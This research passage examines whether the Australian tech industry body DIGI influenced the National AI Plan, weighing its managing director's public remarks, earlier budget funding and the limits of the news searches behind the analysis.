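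When the National AI Plan came out, DIGI's managing director, Sunita Bose, said it brought clarity to the government's approach and welcomed the AI Safety Institute. In The Educator's *National AI Plan announced*, Bose called for "thoughtful regulation" that supports responsible innovation, and said DIGI would keep working with the government on policies and industry codes. Bose's quoted remarks do not mention the guardrails or their disappearance.

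The plan followed the order of reform that DIGI had recommended. But many others, including the banks, the Tech Council and the commission itself, had also argued for starting with existing law, so the match is weak evidence of DIGI's influence. The government had also begun this work early. Its May 2024 budget provided just under A$40 million over five years for safe and responsible AI, including work to clarify and strengthen existing laws. DIGI's request to the Senate inquiry used nearly the same wording.

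Two news searches found no reaction from DIGI to the regulator announced in November 2026. They did not cover ministers' diaries or documents released under freedom of information law, which would be the best sources of evidence of meetings between DIGI and the government.
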